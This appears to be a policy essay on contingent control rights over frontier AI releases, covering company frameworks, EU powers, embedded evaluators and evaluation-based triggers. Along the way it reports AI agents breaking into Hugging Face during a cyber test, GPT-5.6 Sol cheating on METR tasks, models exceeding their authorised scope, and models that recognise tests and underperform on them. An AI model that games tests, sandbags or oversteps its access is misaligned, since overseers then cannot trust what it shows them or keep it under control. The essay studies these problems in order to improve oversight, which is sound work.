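| AGI panel, October 2025 | AGI as the contract defines it | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Exclusivity, research rights and revenue payments end |
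| April 2026 terms | Dates and a payment cap | Anyone with a calendar and the accounts | Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's payments end |
| The Trust's phase-in | $6 billion raised plus eight months, or a fixed date | Anyone with a calendar and the accounts | The Trust can elect a board majority |
| End of the Class F share | Fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days | Anyone who knows the definition of "eligible" | Class A holders gain the founders' votes |

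Like the parties to venture capital contracts, the companies had good reason to prefer triggers based on money and dates, because a condition such as the end of 2030 can be verified without a panel of experts. But such triggers don't depend on what happens to the technology. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI would owe the same percentage of its revenue in 2029 whether it had built AGI or made no progress, unless it had already reached the cap.

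A fixed date or a sum of money is an acceptable trigger when the parties only want to divide profits. A safety clause exists because a model's abilities might change suddenly, so neither can replace a test of those abilities. Either could still serve as a backstop. For example, a safety board could gain authority when a model reaches a capability threshold or on a fixed date, whichever came first, so that a developer could not postpone the transfer forever by disputing the test.

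### Who decides on a release

None of these clauses passes authority over a release to someone else because of a safety evaluation. The AGI clause moved commercial rights, and the phase-in moved the power to elect board members. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it holds this power at all times, regardless of test results.

The Trust can influence a release only indirectly. It elects directors, and they supervise the chief executive, who runs the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss him. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the trustees objected to a release, they might have to replace directors first, and the model could be in use before the new directors met.

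One provision in Anthropic's certificate comes closer to a capability trigger. According to loops, the company had to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could then ask its directors to act, but it could not veto the transfer.

Such a warning helps only if the Trust's directors can act on it. In the summer of 2026, one of the Trust's seats was empty. Even if the Trust had received a warning and persuaded all three of its directors to oppose the transfer, it could still have lost on the chief executive's deciding vote.

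## Who decides on AI releases now, and which decisions could pass to someone else

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, insiders both judge whether a model is dangerously capable and decide whether to release it. In 2026 OpenAI used this process for a model at the company's highest level of cyber risk, and kept authority over the release throughout. Outsiders have gained more access to AI developers, but most can only examine a model and report on it. The European Commission is the main exception, because it can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market.

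### The procedure at each company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the policy, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether its assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or deploy. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving the report.

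Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports to model releases, so if it releases a much more capable model between two reports, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers a review that takes place before internal use. But in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that a second framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement this policy, has no binding provisions on internal use.

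Anthropic's leaders can also propose changes to the thresholds. The company revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The board approves such changes after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them. There may be good reasons for each revision, but leaders who can get a threshold changed have less need to dispute a test result.

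Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

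OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the safety framework that California law requires and as a summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said when it published this document in May that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The company is freer to change those practices, and in August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

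The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call their thresholds critical capability levels. Google's own staff test whether a model has reached one. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google makes it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the written argument that it is safe.

| Company | Who judges whether a model has reached a threshold | Who approves release | Who can overrule them |
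|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | The board, and in one case the Trust |
| OpenAI | Staff, with the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Google's staff | An internal governance body | Google's senior leadership |

### The one contingent clause

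Anthropic's policy contains a contingent control right. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses that term for the argument that a developer's model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same risk.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the condition as a decision "partly based" on such an argument. The wording in version 3.4 is narrower and gives the board and the Trust a say only if the argument plays a major role. If the decision rests partly on the argument and Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high, the company has to provide extra analysis.

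It makes sense to move control at this point, because leaders who feel pressure from competitors may accept risks that the public would not. But the condition is hard to verify. If the two executives wrote twenty pages about their safeguards and one page about rival models, they could claim that the one page played only a minor role. The policy also makes one of the two, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for interpreting its terms, so a person who would lose sole control also judges whether the condition has been met.

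The clause also requires approval of a report, which may cover models that customers already use. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw those models if the Trust refused approval.

Another part of the same policy has a better mechanism. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that too much is missing. Anthropic could similarly let the Trust declare on its own that the argument about rivals played a major role.

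### Why a standing veto is different

Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI's restructuring to proceed in October 2025 on terms that let the company's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This veto is a form of permanent shared control, because the committee holds it whether a model is harmless or dangerous. A bad test result may give the committee a reason to use the veto, but it does not transfer any right to the committee.

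The leadership cannot escape a standing veto by disputing a test. But a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing, so a committee that is busy, badly informed or reluctant to confront the chief executive can let a dangerous model through without voting for it.

OpenAI could add a contingent right to the committee's existing veto. The committee could still stop any release, but once a model reached the Critical level, the leadership would also need the committee's explicit approval to release it. If the committee took no action, the release would then be blocked rather than allowed.

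### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. The night before, it had concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model.

OpenAI already had reason to worry about its unreleased models. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

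OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI decided to accept that overhead and decided when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

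On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported that day that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI chose the safeguards, the users and the release date. Its framework gave these decisions to its leadership, but the committee could intervene.

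The choice of trigger determines how long a safety board has to examine a model before release. OpenAI's first customers got the model 27 days after the company's first public warning, but only two days after the formal designation. If control had passed to a safety board on 1 September, the board would have had almost no time. If it had passed when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, the board would have had nearly four weeks, slightly less than the 30 days Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report.

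Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said this was because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that a developer's leadership will sometimes hold back a valuable model without an outsider forcing it to, though the same leadership could also reverse that decision.

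OpenAI made further changes in November. Its *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a new product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, and Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes two ways OpenAI can stop a model during research. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also order a research workload to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. Only the right to give this order is a control right, because the automatic stop follows a fixed rule. OpenAI currently holds that right, but the same mechanism would make it practical for an outside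 party to hold it too.

### What outsiders can decide

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

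So the Commission can make decisions as well as examine models, and its power to demand safeguards after a worrying evaluation works much like a contingent right. But developers do not need its approval to release a model, and the Act largely does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission is therefore better placed to withdraw a dangerous model than to prevent its release.

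Illinois' SB 315 provides for auditors, who examine a company and report on it. The company still decides what to release. An audit could supply evidence for someone else's decision, but it does not itself transfer control.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or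 details of the models' architecture.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

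These arrangements may still improve decisions. An executive who knows that METR will publicly describe a reckless release has a reason to delay it. But the companies choose their evaluators, and NDTV reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

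UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Supervisors place permanent examiners in the largest banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR has no such authority behind it, and its only sanction is a public report.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, but the policy does not give them that authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Such a law could move decisions out of the company, depending on who enforced the limits.

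### Six decisions that could move separately

Decisions about a model differ in how quickly someone has to make them and in how much of the result they can undo:

| Decision | Time available | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Days or weeks to approve a run, but seconds or minutes to stop one that is going wrong | A paused run can usually resume, but damage the model has done outside the company remains |
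| Internal use | Days to approve, minutes to stop | The company can cut off access, but cannot always find or repair what the model has changed |
| Limited release | Days or weeks | The company can revoke access, but users keep what they have learned or made |
| General release | Weeks, if testing starts early enough | Mostly, if the company runs the model itself, and not at all if it publishes the weights |
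| Removal of safeguards | Days for a trusted user with a clear need | The company can restore the safeguards, but cannot take back answers it has already given |
| Withdrawal | Hours, or minutes during an attack | The company can restore the service, though customers may have suffered losses |

These times are rough judgements, since no framework sets a deadline for all six. Even so, they suggest that a single recipient may struggle to take over all of them. A board that meets once a month could approve a general release, but it could not act in time to stop a training run in which a model had just reached the internet.

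Suppose a released model gives one dangerous answer an hour to people who have found a way around its safeguards. If only a board that needs three days to meet could withdraw the model, it would give 72 such answers first, compared with one if a duty officer could suspend it within an hour. If the alarm was false, customers would lose some hours of service, and the board could reverse the suspension at its next meeting.

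Stopping training or access is usually easier to undo than allowing it. A clause can therefore let one person suspend either on weak evidence, and require a slower decision by several people before it resumes. For Astra, the same executives could make both decisions. Separating the two decisions would let an outsider impose a short pause without gaining permanent control over the model.

Internal use needs its own provision, because a clause that covers only public release leaves the leadership free to use a dangerous model inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any customer had access to the system responsible. If a model speeds up a developer's research, the developer may also value internal use more than a release, so it might accept a delay to the release and keep using the model internally.

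Safeguards also need a separate provision because a developer can change them without releasing a new model. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests, and OpenAI gave a small group fuller access to Astra's cyber abilities. Such exemptions can help people who defend computer networks. But if a safety board approves a model with its filters on, and the leadership can later switch them off for whole groups of customers, those customers could receive a product the board did not approve.

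## Whether a capability evaluation can serve as the trigger

A capability evaluation can trigger a transfer of control if the clause specifies in advance how testers run it, how they count doubtful results and what happens if the outcome is unclear. Current evaluations leave a lot of room for doubt. In June, METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle software tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. Such a result may justify letting someone other than the developer's leadership decide on a release, even though it is a weak reason to ban one.

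### What a good trigger needs

A trigger should track the danger the parties are worried about, and it should occur before the decision has been settled. A third party should be able to check it, and neither side should be able to distort it easily. The contract should define it clearly enough that the parties rarely argue about whether it has occurred.

Few triggers do well on all of these points. A safety board cares about "a serious risk to the public", but lawyers could argue for years over whether one exists. They would have much less to argue about if the trigger were "a score of 70 on an agreed test", but that score may have little to do with the risk.

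The financial ratios in loan covenants are a reasonable compromise. An accountant can check them, but they track the danger only loosely, as the many breaches at healthy companies show. Managers also have some freedom in how they draw up their accounts.

### A drug approval that came 36 days late

Buyers and sellers of a drug company often disagree about what its experimental drugs are worth. They can get around this with a contingent value right, a promise to pay the sellers more if an agreed event occurs (pharmaphorum, *BMS/Celgene merger payout evaporates as CVR deadline passes*). Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* presents these payments as a model of clarity because they usually depend on something nobody can dispute, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a treatment by a certain date.

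When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share, or $6.4 billion in total according to BioPharma Dive, if the FDA approved three drugs on time. One of the drugs, a cell therapy for lymphoma, needed approval by 31 December 2020. The FDA approved it on 5 February 2021, 36 days late, so the shareholders did not receive the additional payment (Insurance Journal, 2021).

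The parties agreed about the dates but still ended up in court. UMB Bank, acting for the shareholders, claimed that the buyer, Bristol Myers, had not worked diligently to get the approval. The FDA had found problems at two factories where the company planned to make the therapy. A judge dismissed the suit in September 2024 because the bank had not properly become the shareholders' trustee, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. In December 2025 he let a new suit proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that he found the bank had sufficiently alleged a breach of good faith in the way Bristol Myers took the rights off the stock exchange.

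A clear event is not enough if one party controls the work that leads to it. Bristol Myers managed the approval process and saved billions when the process ran past its deadline. An AI developer similarly decides when testing starts and how much effort goes into it. If control passes only when a test shows danger, the developer's leadership keeps control for as long as the test is unfinished. The clause should leave the party that can cause a delay worse off if one occurs.

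### A hurricane that missed by a millibar or two

Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money to the insured party if an agreed disaster occurs. Early bonds were vague about what counted, and Reuters mentions a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. The market then moved towards physical measurements, such as the wind speed at a given place.

Jamaica's $150 million bond, issued in 2024, used air pressure at the centre of a storm as its trigger, because lower pressure usually means stronger wind. Neither Jamaica nor the investors could change that pressure. The bond divided the country into 19 areas and would pay out only if the pressure fell below a set level in at least one of them (Insurance Journal, 2024). The US National Hurricane Center reported the pressure and the storm's path, and a separate company, AIR Worldwide, worked out whether the bond should pay.

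When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, the bond paid nothing, although the prime minister had declared a disaster area (Insurance Journal, 2025). Artemis, a news site about such bonds, reported that the storm had crossed two areas where the bond's pressure limits were 950 and 940 millibars. A Moody's researcher told Fortune that the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones" (*Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). The smallest possible payout was 30% of the bond, so the difference cost Jamaica at least $45 million.

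The bond's defenders replied that it had worked as intended. Michael Bennett of the World Bank, which issued it, told Fortune that it covered only rare disasters and that "the parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print". Artemis quoted a specialist who estimated that Beryl was not severe enough for the layer of risk the bond covered, though he admitted that he had too little data to be sure. When Hurricane Melissa struck the following year, the same trigger paid out the full $150 million, according to the World Bank (2025). Jamaica then chose a similar design for a new $200 million bond, even though the old trigger had not paid out for Beryl. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* (2026) describes the new design as a grid of 19 boxes with pressure limits.

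Basis risk is the gap between a trigger and the actual loss. Jamaica can accept some of it because its bond only pays out money, which can arrive after the storm. A safety clause has to transfer authority before the harm occurs, so the parties need a forecast, whereas the bondholders need only a measurement.

| Trigger | Does it track what matters? | Does it arrive in time? | Who can check it? | Who could distort it? |
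|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan ratio | Loosely | Usually, at a quarterly test | An accountant | Managers, to some extent |
| FDA approval by a date | Well | Yes, for a payment | Anyone | The buyer, by working slowly |
| Hurricane pressure | Fairly well | Yes, for a payment | Anyone | Nobody |
| AI evaluation score | Loosely | Only if testing starts early | Someone with access to the model | The developer, and perhaps the model |

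### From test tasks to a verdict

An evaluation score looks like a pressure reading, but it depends on far more choices. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows most of them.

METR tests models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doesn't directly measure a model's ability in biology, and even a biology test may measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues point out that many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer through shortcuts.

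The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. An evaluator with only the public version might see more refusals and report a lower ability. More time, better tools or a better prompt can also raise a score, so two evaluators could honestly run the same tasks and get different scores.

#### How to count cheating

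METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to score well by exploiting flaws in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task forbids. METR got these results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
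| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The same test runs can produce such different time horizons because the result depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. If testers count the cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30%, so its time horizon must be shorter than 30 hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 30 hours. If they discard those runs, the rate is exactly 50%, but it is based on only 12 attempts.

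METR's usual method makes sense for measuring software skill, since a model that found the hidden answers has not shown that it can do the work. But for a clause about cyberattacks, a model's ability to break the rules of its test environment might be evidence of danger, so another evaluator could reasonably assign different scores to some runs in which the model cheated. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators might disagree about the rate of cheating even if they agree on how to score it.

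#### How to treat uncertainty

Suppose a clause transfers control when a model's time horizon reaches 24 hours. The leadership would keep control under METR's usual method, which gives a best estimate of 11.3 hours, but would lose it under either of the other methods. The parties would therefore have good reason to dispute the scoring.

They could avoid most of that fight by having control pass unless the whole confidence interval lies below 24 hours. The interval for the usual method runs up to 40 hours, so control would pass under that method as well as under the other two treatments of cheating. The rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for better testing, because a more precise test makes it easier to show that a model is below the threshold. But a small or noisy test would give the board control over many harmless models.

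#### Who makes the final judgement

METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was a judgement about all the evidence, and the other test scores came from OpenAI, whose model was under review.

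OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it. It still warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. An evaluator whose finding triggers a transfer of control must be free to report it to the recipient without the developer's permission.

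### Getting from ability to danger

Evaluators who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the main developers. OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level and remain below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

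The paper proposes to translate such thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is the difference between the estimated harm with the model and without it. The researchers then multiply this difference by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for release through a public service, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for published weights.

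Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, for a total of $50 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $120 million, so the model adds $70 million. If releasing the model only to vetted users is assumed to add a tenth as much harm, that release adds $7 million. A clause with a threshold of $50 million in added harm would transfer the decision about a public release but leave the decision about a limited one with the leadership, which seems sensible.

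Nobody knows the numbers well. Anterola and colleagues put the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, using an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. Errors can also multiply. If an attack has five stages and the model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. If the true figure for each stage is 90%, it works 59% of the time. The researchers found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons.

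Expected harm is good for setting a threshold but makes a poor trigger, because each side could defend a different figure. A drafter would do better to calculate it once, before signing, and use the result to choose the test score written into the clause.

Most developers have not gone that far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The paper also found it unclear who would make the final decision on steps such as a pause in development. The scores cover only what the documents promise, and a company may do more in practice, but a recipient can enforce only those written promises.

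### When models outgrow the test

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so one lucky or unlucky result among them can greatly change the estimate of a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour range before GPT-5.6 Sol.

Biology tests have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reported that its models passed most of the quick tests it ran. The company could no longer argue strongly from those tests that a model was safe, but passing them did not show that a model was dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

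If models outgrow the test and every new one crosses the threshold, the safety board gains control of every new model, and the parties end up with permanent outside control that they never chose. The clause therefore needs a way to replace its test. The recipient or an outside tester should have to agree to the replacement, because the leadership alone could regain control by choosing a test that new models wouldn't trigger. Until one of them agrees, the old test should stay in force.

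### Models that recognise a test

AI models, unlike hurricanes, may behave differently when they are being measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell a test from real use, and that in experiments some have done worse on tests than they could have. A dangerous ability might then go undetected until after release. It is uncertain how often this happens outside experiments.

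A model's own comments don't reliably show whether it recognizes a test. The safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than its predecessor did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without mentioning them.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a test before release cannot settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

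*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. So a low score should keep control with the leadership only if the testers also document how hard they tried to raise the score. A genuine high score is harder to dismiss, because a model cannot do well on a sound test without some real ability.

### What misses and false alarms cost

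In this illustration, 10 in every 100 models are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control passes to the board | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| The leadership keeps control | 2 | 81 | 83 |

The trigger fires 17 times, but only 8 of those are correct, so a developer could fairly complain that more than half of the transfers were unnecessary.

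Now suppose detection falls to 40%, perhaps because models have begun to underperform on the test. The test then catches 4 dangerous models and misses 6. False alarms stay at 9, so the trigger fires 13 times instead of 17. An outsider who saw only the number of transfers might conclude that models had become safer. The parties should therefore check the test itself from time to time, for example by comparing its results with what released models can actually do.

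False alarms matter much less if they transfer a decision than if they ban a release. Suppose the developer gains 50 from each release and loses 2 from the delay caused by each board review. Banning all 17 models that fail the test would lose 9 × 50 = 450 from the 9 safe ones. Reviewing all 17 would lose 17 × 2 = 34, as long as the board then released the safe ones.

The threshold can also be lower when false alarms cost less. A stricter test that caught 9 of the 10 dangerous models but cleared only 70% of the safe ones would produce 27 false alarms. Under a ban, the 18 additional false alarms would cost the developer 900. Under a transfer, the board would review 36 models instead of 17, at an additional cost of 38. Catching one more dangerous model could easily justify an additional cost of 38, but might not justify one of 900.

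The advantage of a transfer over a ban depends on the board's judgement. A ban stops all 8 dangerous models that the test catches, whereas a board might release one by mistake. In the example, a transfer saves 450 − 34 = 416 compared with a ban. If releasing a dangerous model does 500 worth of harm, or 450 after subtracting the 50 that the release is worth, the transfer is still better if the board releases fewer than about 12% of the dangerous models it reviews. If the harm is 5,000 rather than 500, that limit falls to about 1%. For the worst dangers, a fixed ban may therefore be better if the board is often wrong.

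### Other possible triggers

A developer can quickly declare that it cannot rule out a danger, and it can base that declaration on everything its staff know. But leaders who would lose authority by making the declaration have a reason to wait for more evidence, so a declaration works better as an additional trigger than as the only one.

An expert panel can weigh evidence that no single score captures and notice when a test has become too easy. But a panel is slower than a test, needs access to the model, and its members may disagree. It also needs someone to start the process, which was a weakness of the panel in OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement. A clause could limit the panel to a narrow question, such as whether the testers tried hard enough, so that it would not have to decide from scratch whether a model is dangerous.

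#### Incidents

An incident is much stronger evidence than a test score, but it may come too late. Incidents inside the developer can still happen early enough, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company released its next flagship model.

A trigger based on "loss of control" over AI would need a carefully written definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed how writers define the term and found no agreement. The definition in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. According to Transformer, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks. If a quarter of those cases met the senators' definition, a company that ran 16,000 such tasks a day would set off the trigger about ten times a day.

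Other definitions require that people have no clear way to regain control. A clause based on one of these would give the board authority over a system that nobody could control any longer. Stix and colleagues suggest ranking events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A drafter could use both scales to describe an event between these extremes, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers that the developer failed to stop within an hour.

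#### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. The developer can estimate it before training begins, and an auditor could check it against data centre records, so it is fairly hard to dispute. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, which a limit on training compute would not account for. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models must undergo the more expensive tests.

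#### Failure to show safety by a deadline

A clause could also transfer control unless the developer shows by a set date that the model is safe enough. This removes the reward for delay that made the Celgene payment contentious, because the developer's leadership would lose authority if it tested slowly. The developer would also pay for the evidence, which is fair because it has the best access to the model.

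If control passes unless the developer shows that its model is safe, someone has to decide what counts as showing safety. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Control would therefore always pass if the clause required such assurances, and would never pass if it accepted any report the developer filed. A workable clause would name the tests the developer has to complete and the outside tester who has to confirm them.

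| Trigger | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | The parties can fix the test in advance | It may miss dangers, and models outgrow it |
| Developer's declaration | It is quick and uses inside knowledge | The leadership loses control by making it |
| Expert panel's finding | It can take all the evidence into account | It is slow and needs access |
| Incident | It shows what a model actually did | It may come too late |
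| Training compute | It is available before testing starts | It tracks danger poorly |
| No proof of safety by a deadline | Delay costs the developer | The standard of proof is hard to set |

Combining triggers can make up for the weaknesses of each one. For example, compute could determine which models need testing, a test score could trigger the transfer of control over the release, and a deadline could trigger it if the developer had not produced a score in time.

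### Are capability thresholds too imprecise?

Anthropic has made the strongest practical case against relying on thresholds. After using them for more than two years, it found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the argument. If the developer's experts cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a clause that removes the leadership's authority at that point may seem arbitrary, and the leadership will probably contest it.

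Yet Anthropic introduced the safeguards in those ambiguous cases anyway. Evidence too weak to prove danger was still enough to justify an expensive precaution. A transfer of control also requires less than proof, because the recipient can examine the model and approve the release.

An agreement made in advance also avoids part of the difficulty Anthropic describes. The company was trying to persuade outsiders who had never agreed on what its thresholds meant or what they would do if a model reached one. Parties to a contract settle both points before they know which model will be affected. They can agree, for example, that an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold. The leadership might later regret that rule, but it could not claim that the result was too ambiguous for the rule to apply.

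Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary near the cutoff, whether it applies to a storm or a company. Lenders can allow for this by waiving a breach, but Jamaica's bond had no stage for that kind of discretion. An AI clause that starts a review is more like the loan, and an error near the cutoff would usually mean some delay for the developer.

The defence fails if the test provides almost no information. Suppose it flags 80% of dangerous models and also 80% of safe ones. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, it would flag 80 models, and 8 of those would be dangerous, the same one in ten that the parties would expect if they picked models at random. In that case the parties would do better to give one side permanent control, and the theory of noisy signals gives the leadership little reason to expect that it should be that side.

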